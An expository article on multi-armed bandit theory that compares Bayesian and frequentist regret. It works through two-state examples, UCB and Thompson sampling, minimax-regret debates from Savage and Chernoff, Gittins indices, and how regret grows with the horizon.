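# Bayesian and Frequentist Regret: Two Ways to Score Sequential Decisions, and When Each Is Justified

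## Learning by acting, and how regret is counted

Regret is the usual score for a learner that must act repeatedly before it knows how much reward each action gives. It is the expected reward the learner loses compared with an imagined oracle that knows the truth and always takes the best action. This loss depends on the truth, so we must decide how to handle that dependence to get a single number. A frequentist treats the truth as fixed but unknown and wants the loss to be small whatever the truth is, which in practice often means measuring the loss under the worst truth in some class. A Bayesian averages the loss over a prior, a probability distribution over the possible truths. The two scores can rank the same policies in opposite order.

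The problem goes back to William R. Thompson, a pathologist who in 1933 objected to medical trials that assign the next patient without using the results so far. *Learning the Distribution with Largest Mean* (Kaufmann and Garivier, 2017) restates his setting as a doctor with several treatments of unknown efficacy, who learns about a treatment only by prescribing it and wants to heal as many patients as possible along the way. The name "multi-armed bandit" came later. According to *Bandit Algorithms*, by Lattimore and Szepesvári, Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush studied learning in the 1950s with mice in a T-shaped maze, and then with people at a slot machine with two levers. The statistician Herbert Robbins introduced regret and minimax regret in 1952. But much of the early work averaged over a prior, and the frequentist approach took its modern form only with a paper by Lai and Robbins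 in 1985.

### The bandit problem

A bandit problem runs for T rounds, where T is called the horizon. In each round the learner picks one of K actions, or arms, and receives a random reward whose distribution depends only on the arm. An unknown parameter θ determines all these distributions; in the simplest case, θ is the list of the K mean rewards. A policy π is a rule, possibly randomised, that picks the next arm based on the arms picked and rewards received so far. The learner's choice in one round does not affect the arms or reward distributions available in later rounds, which distinguishes bandits from the wider field of reinforcement learning.

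The learner sees only the reward of the arm it picks, which is called bandit feedback. In *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, Foster and Rakhlin (2023) give an example where this makes a greedy learner fail. One arm always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise 0. The greedy learner tries each arm once, then always plays the one with the higher average so far. With probability 1/4, the better arm gives 0 on its only trial and the learner never plays it again. The learner then loses 1/4 in expectation on every later round, so its expected loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds T. Over 1000 rounds, this case adds about 62 to the expected loss. If the learner saw both rewards in every round, the greedy approach would work well, because its estimate of the better arm would improve even when it played the other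 one. Under bandit feedback, the learner has to spend some rounds on arms that currently look worse (exploration), which leaves fewer rounds for the arm that looks best (exploitation).

### Regret as a curve

Write μ_a(θ) for the mean reward of arm a, μ*(θ) for the largest of these means, and X_t for the reward in round t. The fixed-parameter regret, also known as frequentist regret, is

$$R(T,\pi,\theta) \;=\; T\mu^*(\theta) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} X_t\Big] \;=\; \sum_{a} \Delta_a(\theta)\,\mathbb{E}_\theta[N_a(T)],$$

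where the gap Δ_a = μ* − μ_a is what one play of arm a costs on average, and N_a(T) counts how often the policy plays that arm. The right-hand form makes regret easy to compute by hand: count the expected plays of each inferior arm and multiply by its gap.

For a given policy and horizon, R is a curve over θ. Lattimore and Szepesvári describe regret for this reason as a criterion with many objectives, one for each possible environment. No policy can have the lowest curve everywhere, since the policy that plays arm 3 in every round has zero regret wherever arm 3 is best. Comparing two policies whose curves cross requires some way of reducing a curve to a number. The worst-case regret over a class Θ of parameters is the curve's highest point,

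$$\sup_{\theta\in\Theta} R(T,\pi,\theta),$$

and the minimax regret is the smallest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve. The Bayesian regret is the curve's average height under a prior Q,

$$BR(T,\pi,Q) \;=\; \int R(T,\pi,\theta)\,dQ(\theta).$$

Each reduction needs an input that the data do not supply. Somebody has to choose both Q and the class Θ. Enlarging Θ can raise the worst case but never lower it.

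Each regret score treats the sources of randomness differently. *On Worst-case Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling* (Hamidi and Bayati, 2020) lists three sources: noise in the rewards, the unknown parameter θ, and any randomisation by the learner. Fixed-parameter regret averages over the noise and the learner's randomisation while holding θ fixed. Worst-case regret takes the same averages and then the maximum over θ. Bayesian regret averages over all three sources. If the prior puts all its mass on one θ, Bayesian regret equals the fixed-parameter regret at that θ, so fixed-parameter regret is formally a special case of Bayesian regret.

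Terminology varies across the literature, but the definitions have stayed stable. Many authors say "Bayes risk" for Bayesian regret, and Hamidi and Bayati use "worst-case regret" as another name for frequentist regret in general. Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, give both Regret(T, π, θ) and its expectation under the prior, and *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) does the same for regret given the mean rewards.

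### An example with two states

Arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise 0, and the learner knows this. Arm B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 in state G and 0.4 in state L, and otherwise 0. The parameter θ is the state, and the horizon is T = 1000. Each play of the worse arm reduces expected reward by 0.1 in either state.

A learner could always play A, which has regret 0 in state L and 100 in state G, or always play B, which has regret 100 in L and 0 in G. It could also try B for 100 rounds, then keep playing B for the remaining 900 if B won more than 50 of them, and otherwise switch to A. In state G, the learner wrongly switches to A only if B wins 50 or fewer trial rounds, which has probability 0.027. Playing A for 900 rounds would then add 90 to the regret, so the expected regret is about 2.4. In state L, the 100 trial rounds always add 10 to the regret, and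 B still passes the trial with probability 0.017, which adds about 1.5 on average.

| Policy | Regret in G | Regret in L | Worst case | Average, weight 0.5 on G | Average, weight 0.99 on G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 99 |
| Always B | 0 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 1.0 |
| Try B 100 times | 2.4 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 7.0 | 2.5 |

The trial is better by a wide margin both in the worst case and under an even prior. With a prior weight of 0.99 on G, "always B" has the lower average regret, 1.0 against 2.5, even though its regret is 100 if the state is L. Average regret is linear in the prior weight, and the lines for these two policies cross at about 0.973. Below about 0.106, "always A" has the lowest average regret. Few people could say whether their confidence in G is 0.97 or 0.98, yet the Bayesian recommendation depends on it. Near the crossing, the choice hardly affects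 average regret, which is about 2.7 for both policies, but it matters a good deal if the state is in fact L.

The frequentist and Bayesian scores both average over the reward noise, so both also hide how much regret varies from run to run. In state G the trial policy loses nothing in 97.3% of runs and 90 in the rest, so its average regret is about 2.4, though no single run has a regret near that. *Toward the Optimal Regret-Instability Trade-off in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) notes more generally that two algorithms with similar regret can divide their plays very differently from run to run.

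None of the three policies is optimal. The trial policy wastes information because it checks B's results only once, at round 100. Suppose the learner instead keeps a running count of B's wins minus its losses, plays B until the count reaches −10, and then switches to A for good. In state G the count drifts upwards, and the chance that it ever falls to −10 is (0.4/0.6)^10, about 0.017, so the regret is at most 1.7. In state L the count falls by 0.2 per play on average and reaches −10 after about 50 plays, so the regret is at most 5. This stopping rule beats the 100-round trial in both states, so no prior or worst-case argument could justify choosing the trial over it. Moving the threshold to −22 lowers the average regret under the 0.99 prior to about 0.12, far below the 1.0 of "always B", but raises the worst case to 11.

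The rule never returns to B once it has left, and it loses nothing by this. In problems where one arm's payoff is known, Lattimore and Szepesvári show that for every policy there is one of this retiring kind whose regret is no higher in any environment. Playing the known arm gives no information, so the learner can do all its experimenting first. Finding the Bayes-optimal policy, the one with the highest expected reward under a given prior, then reduces to deciding when to stop playing the unknown arm, which a computer can solve by working backwards from the last round. They did this for T = 500, a known arm worth 1/2 and a uniform prior on the other arm's mean, and compared the result with a stopping rule built from confidence intervals. The confidence-interval rule stops later, so its regret is lower where the unknown arm is better and higher where it is worse. Its average regret under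 the prior is higher, because the Bayes-optimal policy minimises that average by definition. The Bayes-optimal policy need not have lower regret at every value of the unknown arm's mean.

### Two ways to explore

When there are many arms and the states are hard to list, the Bayes-optimal policy usually takes too much computation to find, so most of the literature studies simpler rules. Two of these rules matter most for comparing Bayesian and frequentist regret.

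An upper-confidence-bound (UCB) policy plays the arm whose plausible mean reward is highest. In the version that Foster and Rakhlin analyse, rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the learner fixes a small probability δ with which its intervals may fail. Before each round it computes for every arm

$$\text{average reward so far} \;+\; \sqrt{\frac{2\log(2KT^2/\delta)}{n}},$$

where n is the number of times it has played the arm. It plays the arm with the largest total, sees the reward, and updates that arm's average and count. An arm can earn a high total by paying well or by having few plays, so neglected arms come back into contention without any separate exploration schedule.

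If every interval contains its arm's true mean, the upper end of the best arm's interval is at least μ*. The rule plays the arm whose interval has the highest upper end, so the played arm's upper end is also at least μ*. That arm's true mean lies in the same interval, so the loss in that round is at most the interval's width. The width shrinks each time the arm is played, so no arm can cause a large loss many times.

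The constants in such proofs are conservative. With K = 2, T = 1000 and δ = 0.05, the added term is still 0.19 after 1000 plays. In state L of the example, B's total would stay above A's known 0.5 throughout practically every run, and the policy would lose about as much as "always B". Using the fact that B's mean can only be 0.6 or 0.4 fixes this. Optimism then means playing B for as long as G remains plausible. Each win makes the data 1.5 times likelier under G relative to L, and each loss does the reverse, so at a count of −10 the data are about 58 times likelier under L. The stopping rule from the example is a UCB policy that drops G at that point.

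Thompson sampling, or posterior sampling, starts from a prior and updates it by Bayes' rule after every reward to get the posterior. In each round the learner draws one value of θ from the posterior and plays the arm that would be best if that value were true. *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2011) describes this as picking an arm "according to its probability of being the best arm". The learner explores because the posterior is spread out, so a draw will sometimes give a high value to an arm it knows little about. The learner needs no confidence intervals, which Russo and Van Roy count as a practical advantage because the performance of a UCB policy depends heavily on how well its confidence intervals are designed. It does need a prior and a way to sample from the posterior.

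In the two-state example, the posterior odds of G are the prior odds times 1.5 raised to the number of wins minus losses. With an even prior, 10 more losses than wins reduce the probability of G to about 0.017, and Thompson sampling then plays B in roughly one round out of 59. With a prior of 0.99, the same record leaves the probability at 0.63, so the policy still plays B in most rounds. It takes 12 more losses than wins to bring the probability below one half. Thompson sampling also never retires. It keeps switching between A and B, although A's rewards give no information about the state, so by the result on retiring policies some other rule does at least as well in both states. Thompson sampling is therefore not Bayes-optimal in general, even though it is a Bayesian method.

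### Tools and objectives

Thompson sampling uses a prior and UCB does not, but either can be scored by Bayesian regret (BR) or frequentist regret (R). Kaufmann (2016), in *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation*, points out that "tools and objectives can be separated". A posterior distribution is a Bayesian tool and a confidence interval is a frequentist one, but either can be used with either objective. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes the same separation.

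Kaufmann analyzes the frequentist regret of Bayes-UCB, a Bayesian policy that ranks each arm by a high quantile of the posterior distribution of its mean. In round t the quantile has level 1 − 1/(t(log t)^c), with c a constant, so the policy slowly becomes more optimistic over time. She uses the prior only to run the policy, rather than as a belief about θ. Holding θ fixed, she proves that for a large class of priors the regret grows at the best rate any consistently good policy can reach. Agrawal and Goyal had earlier also analyzed the regret of Thompson sampling at fixed parameters.

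It is just as legitimate to analyse a frequentist algorithm by its Bayesian regret. *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes* (2026) does this for UCBVI-BF, a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses no prior. It bounds the algorithm's regret under every prior, including the least favourable one, where the Bayes-optimal policy has its highest regret. The best achievable regret under a prior is no higher than that of any particular algorithm, so a good guarantee for a frequentist algorithm also gives an upper bound for the Bayesian problem. The paper measures regret by conditional value-at-risk, the average regret over the worst fraction of outcomes, which reflects rare bad runs that an expectation can hide.

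The stopping rule in the two-state example contains no prior, but its average of 0.12 was computed under one. With Thompson sampling, a prior can enter both the policy, where it affects which arm the learner plays, and the score, where it weights the possible truths. These two priors can differ. A learner can run Thompson sampling from even odds while a critic averages its regret with weight 0.99 on G, or the other way round. A theorem that assumes the two priors are the same does not cover either case without further argument.

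## What the learner is compared with

Each regret score subtracts the learner's expected reward from that of an oracle who knows θ. Changing what the oracle may do, or replacing it with a different comparator, doesn't affect which of two policies has lower regret averaged over a prior, but it can change which has lower worst-case regret. At a single fixed θ, comparing with the oracle alone doesn't give a useful standard.

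### The oracle drops out of an average

Averaging the regret formula over the prior Q gives two separate terms:

$$BR(T,\pi,Q) \;=\; T\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}\big[\mu^*(\theta)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}\,\mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}X_t\Big].$$

The oracle's term does not depend on π, so it is constant once we fix the horizon, the arms and the prior. The policy with the lowest Bayesian regret is therefore the one with the highest prior-expected reward, and the difference in regret between two policies equals the difference in their prior-expected rewards. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) makes this point for statistical decisions in general, and *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) makes it for planners who weigh costs across scenarios.

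In the two-state example with even odds, the oracle's expected reward is 600 in state G and 500 in state L, or 550 on average. "Always A" earns 500 and the 100-round trial of B earns about 543, so their regrets are 50 and 7.0. If the benchmark were 600 or zero instead of 550, the trial would still lead by 43.

Ratios of regret are less robust. The trial's regret is about a seventh of the regret of "always A", but its reward is only 9% higher. We can show that one policy has lower Bayesian regret than another without an oracle, but we need one to show that it has half the regret.

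The argument also requires a single prior. Lim and Park consider a decision-maker who allows a set of priors and scores each rule under the prior that is worst for it. The oracle's average reward differs between priors, so subtracting it can change which rule scores best. If the set includes every possible prior, this score is the ordinary worst case.

### It does not drop out of a maximum

A learner chooses once between two options whose rewards depend on an unknown state. Option a gives a reward of 8 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, while option b gives 2 and 4. The best achievable rewards are 8 and 4, so the largest regret is 4 for a and 6 for b, and the minimax regret choice is a. Adding option c, which gives 1 and 7, raises the best achievable reward in state 2 to 7. The largest regrets are then 7 for a, 6 for b and 7 for c, so the minimax regret choice changes from a to b.

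| Option | Reward in states 1, 2 | Regret when only a and b exist | Regret when c exists too | Average reward at 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 8, 0 | 0, 4 | 0, 7 | 4 |
| b | 2, 4 | 6, 0 | 6, 3 | 3 |
| c | 1, 7 | | 7, 0 | 4 |

Adding c raises the best achievable reward in state 2 from 4 to 7, which adds 3 to the regret of both a and b there. The largest regrets are now 7 for a, 6 for b and 7 for c, so minimax regret picks b, even though the rewards of a and b have not changed. Under a 50/50 prior, the expected reward of a is 1 higher than that of b, with or without c.

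The example assumes that the chooser must commit to one option. If the chooser may randomize, b is no longer chosen from the larger menu, because playing a with probability 3/7 and c otherwise earns 4 in either state. The minimax-regret choice can still depend on the menu, though. With only a and b available, it plays a with probability 0.6. Adding an option that pays −4 and 7 halves that probability to 0.3 and raises the probability of b to 0.7, even though the best mixture never uses the new option.

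In a bandit, a stronger oracle can also change how policies rank on worst-case regret. Suppose a doctor can use treatments A and B from the two-state example, while the oracle can also use a treatment C that succeeds with probability 0.7 in state L and 0.1 in state G. This adds 200 to the regret of each of the doctor's policies in L and nothing in G. The worst-case regrets become 200 for "always A", 300 for "always B" and 211.5 for the trial, so "always A" now beats the trial on this measure. With even odds on the two states, all three average regrets rise by 100, and the trial still has the lowest.

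Anderson and Zachary point out that minimax regret can also produce cycles. Suppose x gives rewards of 3, 3 and 0 in three states, y gives 1, 4 and 1, and z gives 2 in each. If the choice is between x and y, the largest regret is 1 for x and 2 for y, so minimax regret picks x. By the same margin, it picks y over z and z over x. All three have the same average reward if the states are equally likely.

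### Savage's criterion and Chernoff's objection

In 1951, a year before Robbins's paper on bandits, the statistician Leonard Savage published minimax regret as a general criterion to repair Abraham Wald's older rule, maximin. Maximin looks for the highest worst-case reward and doesn't compare the learner with an oracle. It avoids the menu problem, since it picks b above whether or not c is available, but Savage thought it far too pessimistic. In the two-state bandit, "always A" guarantees 500, and any policy that ever plays B earns less than 500 in state L. Maximin therefore recommends never trying B, however little reward a trial would risk. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, reports the same failure in medical choice, where the maximin decision stays the same whatever the results of a randomised trial.

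Measuring against the oracle removes this problem, because a state in which every option does badly no longer dominates the decision. Anderson and Zachary tested the difference in a simulation with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing the costs at random between 0 and 1. Minimising the worst cost gave an average cost of 0.343, and minimising the worst regret gave 0.329. A planner who knew that the scenarios were equally likely and minimised expected cost would average 0.325, so minimax regret did almost as well in this small problem.

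In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) calls the quantity "loss" because he found "regret" too emotional and likely to suggest that the person will eventually learn how much they lost.

Herman Chernoff raised the menu objection in 1954. He argued that if a criterion selects one of four strategies, removing an undesirable one should not change the selection. Economists call this requirement the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Savage illustrates a violation with a customer who would have bought chicken but chooses duck on hearing that the butcher also has geese.

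Savage accepted the objection and claimed less for minimax regret. He wrote that nobody he knew of maintained that it picks the best act, and called it a "sometimes practical rule of thumb" for cases where a person cannot state probabilities or does not believe in them. He also thought it quite natural for a new option to change a group's choice among the existing ones. For example, a banquet committee about to agree on chicken might well compromise on duck once goose is on offer. By the preface to the 1972 edition, he had abandoned even this weaker claim and listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded frequentistic devices".

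Others deny that the requirement is compelling. Manski replies that the welfare a decision yields is what counts, and that a minimax-regret choice, when it is unique, is never dominated, meaning that no available alternative does at least as well in every state and better in some. He also cites Amartya Sen, who argued in 1993 that one cannot judge a choice rule by internal consistency alone, without its context. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats violations of the requirement as a behavioural sign that the chooser perceives ambiguity. He also gives a set of axioms that only minimax regret satisfies. One of them, as Anderson and Zachary describe it, is a weaker form of independence, under which a new option that does not beat the best existing one in any state cannot change the choice unless it is itself chosen. This condition does not cover option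 c, because c raises the best reward in state 2.

Manski's reply shows that the criterion does not sacrifice reward needlessly, but the reply doesn't help someone who needs a stable ranking of a and b. An unstable ranking can do damage where interested parties control the menu. Anderson and Zachary study public bodies that choose among infrastructure projects by least worst regret, and warn that firms can exploit the rule. In the example, the firm selling b would gain if a rival proposed c. The arms of a bandit are usually fixed before anyone compares policies, and in that case the problem arises mainly when analysts disagree about what the oracle may do.

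### One parameter needs a restricted field

At a single fixed θ, a policy that always plays the best arm for that θ has the lowest regret, as "always A" does in state L. This comparison is useless for measuring how hard θ is, so we have to exclude policies that assume that value of θ.

Lai and Robbins did this in 1985 by considering only uniformly efficient policies, whose regret at every θ grows more slowly than any positive power of T. "Always A" fails the test, since its regret in G is 0.1T. Kaufmann gives their result for standard one-parameter families of reward distributions. If arm a is worse than the best arm, every uniformly efficient policy satisfies

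$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac{\mathbb{E}_\theta[N_a(T)]}{\log T}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\mathrm{KL}(\nu_a,\nu^*)}.$$

Here ν_a and ν* are the reward distributions of arm a and of the best arm. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(ν_a, ν*) is the average amount of evidence, in units of log-likelihood, that one reward from arm a provides against the idea that it came from ν*. Multiplying each arm's plays by its gap turns this into a lower bound on regret, which for large T is about

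$$\log T\,\sum_{a:\,\Delta_a>0}\frac{\Delta_a}{\mathrm{KL}(\nu_a,\nu^*)}.$$

The stopping rule from the two-state example shows where the logarithm comes from. If the learner abandons B for good in state G, it loses 0.1 in every remaining round, or up to 100 when T = 1000. The probability of wrongly abandoning B must shrink like 1/T to keep this expected loss from growing with T. A rule that quits B once its losses exceed its wins by m makes this mistake with probability (2/3)^m, so m must be about 17 when T = 1000. In state L, the learner plays B about 85 times on average before quitting and loses 8.5. Dividing log 1000 by 0.081, the divergence between success rates of 0.4 and 0.6, also gives 85.

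Now let B's success rate be anything between 0 and 1. When the true rate is 0.4, the learner must also rule out rates barely above 0.5. The divergence falls to 0.020, so each play provides much less evidence against those rates. The formula gives about 343 plays and a regret of 34. The true rate is the same in both cases, but the set of possible rates is larger. So the Lai–Robbins bound measures the regret a learner must incur at one θ in order to also perform well at the other values θ might have had.

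The bound applies in the limit of large T, so a policy's regret can be below the leading term at a finite horizon. When T = 1000, quitting at −10 gives a regret of at most 5 in state L, well under the leading term of 8.5. But if the threshold stays at −10 as T grows, the regret in state G grows by about 0.0017 per round, so the rule is not uniformly efficient. A policy that matches the bound is called asymptotically optimal, and Kaufmann's Bayes-UCB is optimal in this sense.

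### The best player who does not know the answer

The oracle starts with knowledge that no learner can have. A Bayesian can also compare the learner with the Bayes-optimal policy, which has the highest expected reward under the prior and so, by the argument about averages, the lowest Bayesian regret. In the two-state example with even odds and T = 1000, that regret is about 3.3, achieved by quitting B at 10 or 11 more losses than wins. The trial policy's regret is 7.0. A little under half of this comes from not knowing the state, and no policy could avoid it. The Bayes-optimal policy would avoid the remaining 3.7 or so.

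In principle we can find the Bayes-optimal policy by dynamic programming. Let p be the current posterior and V_m(p) the highest expected reward with m rounds left. Then V_0 = 0 and

$$V_m(p)\;=\;\max_a\Big\{\mathbb{E}_p[X_a]+\mathbb{E}_p\big[V_{m-1}(p')\big]\Big\},$$

where X_a is the reward from playing arm a and p′ is the posterior after seeing it. The calculation begins with the last round and works backwards. Suppose the probability of G is 0.48 and two rounds remain. B pays 0.496 on average and A pays 0.5, so a learner who cared only about the next reward would play A. But if B wins, the probability of G rises to 0.58 and B is the better arm for the final round; if B loses, the learner can return to A. Starting with B is worth 1.004 in total, against 1.000 for playing A twice. The extra 0.004 is the net value of the information.

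Backward calculation works because a Bayesian's plan is still optimal once the data arrive. Worst-case criteria do not have this property in general, as Lim and Park point out. Minimax regret evaluates a whole plan at its worst θ and does not split naturally into the best choice now and the best choice later. Someone who adopts a minimax-regret rule may therefore want to abandon it after seeing the data.

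The difficulty is the number of possible posteriors. With success-or-failure rewards and independent arms, the posterior depends on the numbers of wins and losses on each arm. Over 1000 rounds, there are about 42 billion possible combinations of these counts with two unknown arms and about 3 × 10^23 with five.

Two classical results avoid this explosion in special cases. Lattimore (2015), in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, describes both. Bradt and colleagues showed in 1956 that with one unknown arm and one known arm, the optimal policy computes an index for the unknown arm, plays it while the index exceeds the known reward, and then switches for good. The index depends only on the posterior and the number of rounds left. We can think of it as a price: the most that a rational learner would pay per round for the right to play the arm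 and to stop whenever it likes. In formula,

$$\gamma_m \;=\;\max\Big\{\gamma:\ \sup_{1\le\tau\le m}\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu-\gamma)\,\tau\big]\ge 0\Big\},$$

where μ is the arm's unknown mean and τ is a stopping time, a rule that decides when to quit using only the rewards seen so far. With two rounds left, B's index equals 0.5 when the probability of G is 0.467. With one round left there is nothing to gain from information, so the index is just the expected reward.

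John Gittins proved a more surprising result in 1979. Suppose there are many unknown arms, independent under the prior, and each one changes only when played. Suppose also that the game never ends and rewards are discounted geometrically, meaning each round's reward is weighted by a fixed fraction of the previous round's weight. Then the Bayes-optimal policy is to compute an index for each arm separately, ignoring the others, and play the arm with the highest index. This requires solving one stopping problem per arm instead of a single problem over all the arms at once.

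The theorem does not carry over to a fixed horizon T without discounting. Lattimore gives counterexamples with normally distributed rewards and notes that the index policy is optimal in general only under geometric discounting. At a finite horizon it is a heuristic, though his theory and experiments for two unknown arms suggest that it is close to optimal. He also bounds its regret at fixed parameters. For normal rewards and priors, he shows that with m ≥ 3 rounds left, an arm's index exceeds its posterior mean by at most σ√(2 log β), where σ is the posterior standard deviation and β = m/(log m)^{3/2}. This bound is about 2.8 standard deviations with 1000 rounds left and 1.5 with 10 left. The Bayesian learner is optimistic, like a UCB policy, but becomes less so as the end approaches.

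### Thompson sampling against the best learner

Thompson sampling needs no dynamic programming, but it can do worse than the optimal policy. *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes* (Sellke and Valiant, 2026) proves that, for every finite horizon, Thompson sampling makes at most twice as many mistakes in expectation as any other policy, where a mistake is a round in which the learner plays any arm but the best. Sudipto Guha and Kamesh Munagala conjectured this in 2014 and proved it for two arms. Sellke and Valiant credit the general proof to an early version of the AI model GPT-5.6.

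The factor of two already appears in a single round. Let q_i be the posterior probability that arm i is the best. The best choice is the arm with the largest q, which is wrong with probability 1 − q_max. Thompson sampling plays arm i with probability q_i, so it is wrong with probability 1 − Σq_i², which is never more than twice 1 − q_max. With two arms and probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, the error rates are 0.01 and 0.0198. Their ratio approaches two as q_max approaches one, so no smaller constant works in general.

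Over many rounds, Thompson sampling might also collect worse information than the optimal policy, and its disadvantage would then compound. To rule this out, Sellke and Valiant compare learners who have each received one free observation, from different arms. They show that a learner given a reward from arm i can imitate one given a reward from arm a, and that the two runs differ in only one play. They then take a second, independent draw of all the arms from the posterior and swap the two draws' values for the arms the learner never played. Because the arms are independent, the swap doesn't change what the learner saw or any of the probabilities. This gives a bound for one extra round, and induction on the horizon completes the proof. The same guarantee holds when later rounds count for less, including under geometric discounting, and when the learner doesn't know when the game will end.

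In the two-state example, each mistake adds 0.1 to regret, so counting mistakes is equivalent to measuring regret. With even odds, the theorem bounds Thompson sampling's Bayesian regret at about 6.6, which is twice the optimal 3.3 but below the trial's 7.0. The bound also limits the regret that results from Thompson sampling never permanently stopping its use of B.

A comparison with the oracle gives a different kind of guarantee, an upper bound on the lost reward in terms of K and T. The bound is often a constant times √(KT log T), as in one of Lattimore's bounds for the index policy. For two arms and 1000 rounds, that expression is about 118 before multiplying by the constant, more than the 100 that the worst policy in the example could lose. The bound also doesn't depend on what the learner knew at the start. By contrast, with a prior of 0.99 on G, the optimal regret is about 0.12, so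 the Sellke–Valiant theorem guarantees that Thompson sampling loses no more than about 0.24.

The advantage reverses when there are many nearly identical arms. Even the best learner may then pick the wrong arm in more than half the rounds, so a guarantee of at most twice as many mistakes allows a mistake in every round. The reward lost can still be tiny. A bound on regret can show this, but a count of mistakes can't, because it gives a gap of 0.001 the same weight as a gap of 0.5. For the same reason, the factor-of-two guarantee does not extend to Bayesian regret when the gaps differ.

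Independence between the arms is essential too. Suppose that one of 100 arms pays 1, the others pay 0, and every arm is equally likely to be the good one. Add an arm that always pays a little less than 1/2, with the exact amount encoding which arm is good. The best learner plays the extra arm once, learns which arm is good, and makes only that one mistake. Thompson sampling never plays the extra arm, because that arm is not the best under any draw from the posterior. It tries the other arms in random order and makes 49.5 mistakes on average before finding the good one.

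## How fast regret grows at one parameter, on average and at worst

The same policy can have regret of order log T at every fixed parameter, log² T on average under a smooth prior, and √T in the worst case. The rates differ because the gap between the arms' mean rewards is constant at a fixed parameter, but in the worst case it can shrink as T grows, to whatever size maximizes regret at that horizon. A smooth prior gives some weight to every small gap, so the average falls between the two. A problem with two arms is enough to derive all three rates.

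### Regret at a single gap

Suppose both arms give rewards between 0 and 1 and their means differ by Δ. No policy's regret can exceed ΔT, and a UCB policy's regret is smaller when the gap is large enough to detect. The lecture notes *Bandit theory part I* (2016) show that a UCB policy with confidence intervals of half-width √(2 log T/n) after n plays stops playing the worse arm after trying it about 8 log T/Δ² times. Its regret is therefore at most 8 log T/Δ, plus 2 for the rare cases where an interval misses the true mean.

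The 8 is conservative, and the notes put the best possible constant at 1/2. Without constants, the regret at gap Δ is roughly

$$R(T,\Delta)\;\approx\;\min\Big(\Delta T,\ \frac{\log T}{\Delta}\Big).$$

For T = 10,000, where log T is 9.2, this gives:

| Gap Δ | ΔT | log T/Δ | Regret (the smaller) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 18 | 18 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 92 | 92 |
| 0.03 | 300 | 307 | 300 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 921 | 100 |
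| 0.001 | 10 | 9,210 | 10 |

Regret is small when the gap is large, because the learner soon detects it, and when the gap is tiny, because even thousands of mistakes add little regret. If the gap stays at 0.5 and T rises from 10,000 to a million, regret rises only from 18 to 28, which is the log T growth that the Lai–Robbins bound describes.

### Averaging over the gap

Now let the gap be random, with a prior density g that is positive at Δ = 0. Independent smooth priors on the two means produce such a density, since nothing in them rules out a near-tie. The two parts of the formula meet at Δ₀ = √(log T/T), so the average regret is about

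$$\int_0^{\Delta_0}\Delta T\,g(\Delta)\,d\Delta\;+\;\int_{\Delta_0}^{1}\frac{\log T}{\Delta}\,g(\Delta)\,d\Delta .$$

If g is uniform on [0, 1], the first integral is ½ log T. The second is log T · log(1/Δ₀), which for large T is about ½ log² T. For any other density g that is continuous and positive at zero, the leading term is ½ g(0) log² T. At T = 10,000 the two integrals for the uniform density are 4.6 and 32, so the average regret is about 37.

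The second logarithm appears because every doubling of the gap contributes equally to the second integral, and the number of doublings between Δ₀ and 1 grows in proportion to log T. For example, gaps between 0.1 and 0.2 contribute 6.4, and so do gaps between 0.05 and 0.1, which are half as likely under the prior but cause twice as much regret.

Near-ties slowly come to dominate the average regret. Gaps below 0.1 have a prior probability of 10%, but they account for 42% of it at T = 10,000 and 72% at T = 100 million. Gaps above any fixed size contribute only a multiple of log T, so their share goes to zero. In the long run, average regret therefore depends mainly on how much probability the prior puts near a tie.

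### The worst gap

The formula is largest where its two parts are equal, at Δ₀ = √(log T/T), and its value there is √(T log T). At T = 10,000 the worst gap is 0.030, with regret of about 300. At T = 1,000,000 it is 0.0037, with regret of about 3,700. The worst gap shrinks as T grows, and a gap of 0.03 gives regret of only about 460 over a million rounds. The hundredfold increase in T multiplies regret by 1.5 at a gap of 0.5, by 2.3 on average (from 37 to 84), and by 12 in the worst case.

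The logarithm under the root comes from the policy, which uses log T in its intervals however often it has played the arm. Suppose it uses log(T/n) instead, where n is the number of times it has played the arm. By the time n reaches 1/Δ², this factor is about log(TΔ²), and the regret at a detectable gap falls to about log(TΔ²)/Δ. This is largest at Δ = e/√T, where it is 0.74√T, or 74 at T = 10,000. The average under the uniform density falls from about ½ log² T to about ¼ log² T. At a fixed gap, the leading term is still log T/Δ.

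Lai (1987), in *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, proposed upper-confidence-bound rules and showed that they are asymptotically optimal in both the Bayesian and the frequentist sense. His exploration term shrinks as an arm is played more, and *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) gives a finite-horizon regret bound for a rule that uses this term.

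### Theorems for smooth priors

For a wide family of one-parameter reward distributions, Lai also proved that no policy's Bayesian regret can grow more slowly than a constant times log² T. The constant depends on the prior through a sum over arms of the prior density of a tie between each arm and the best of the others. Kaufmann concludes that the Bayes-optimal policy has regret of order log² T, so even perfect dynamic programming cannot improve the rate. She also extends the lower bound to independent priors with unbounded support.

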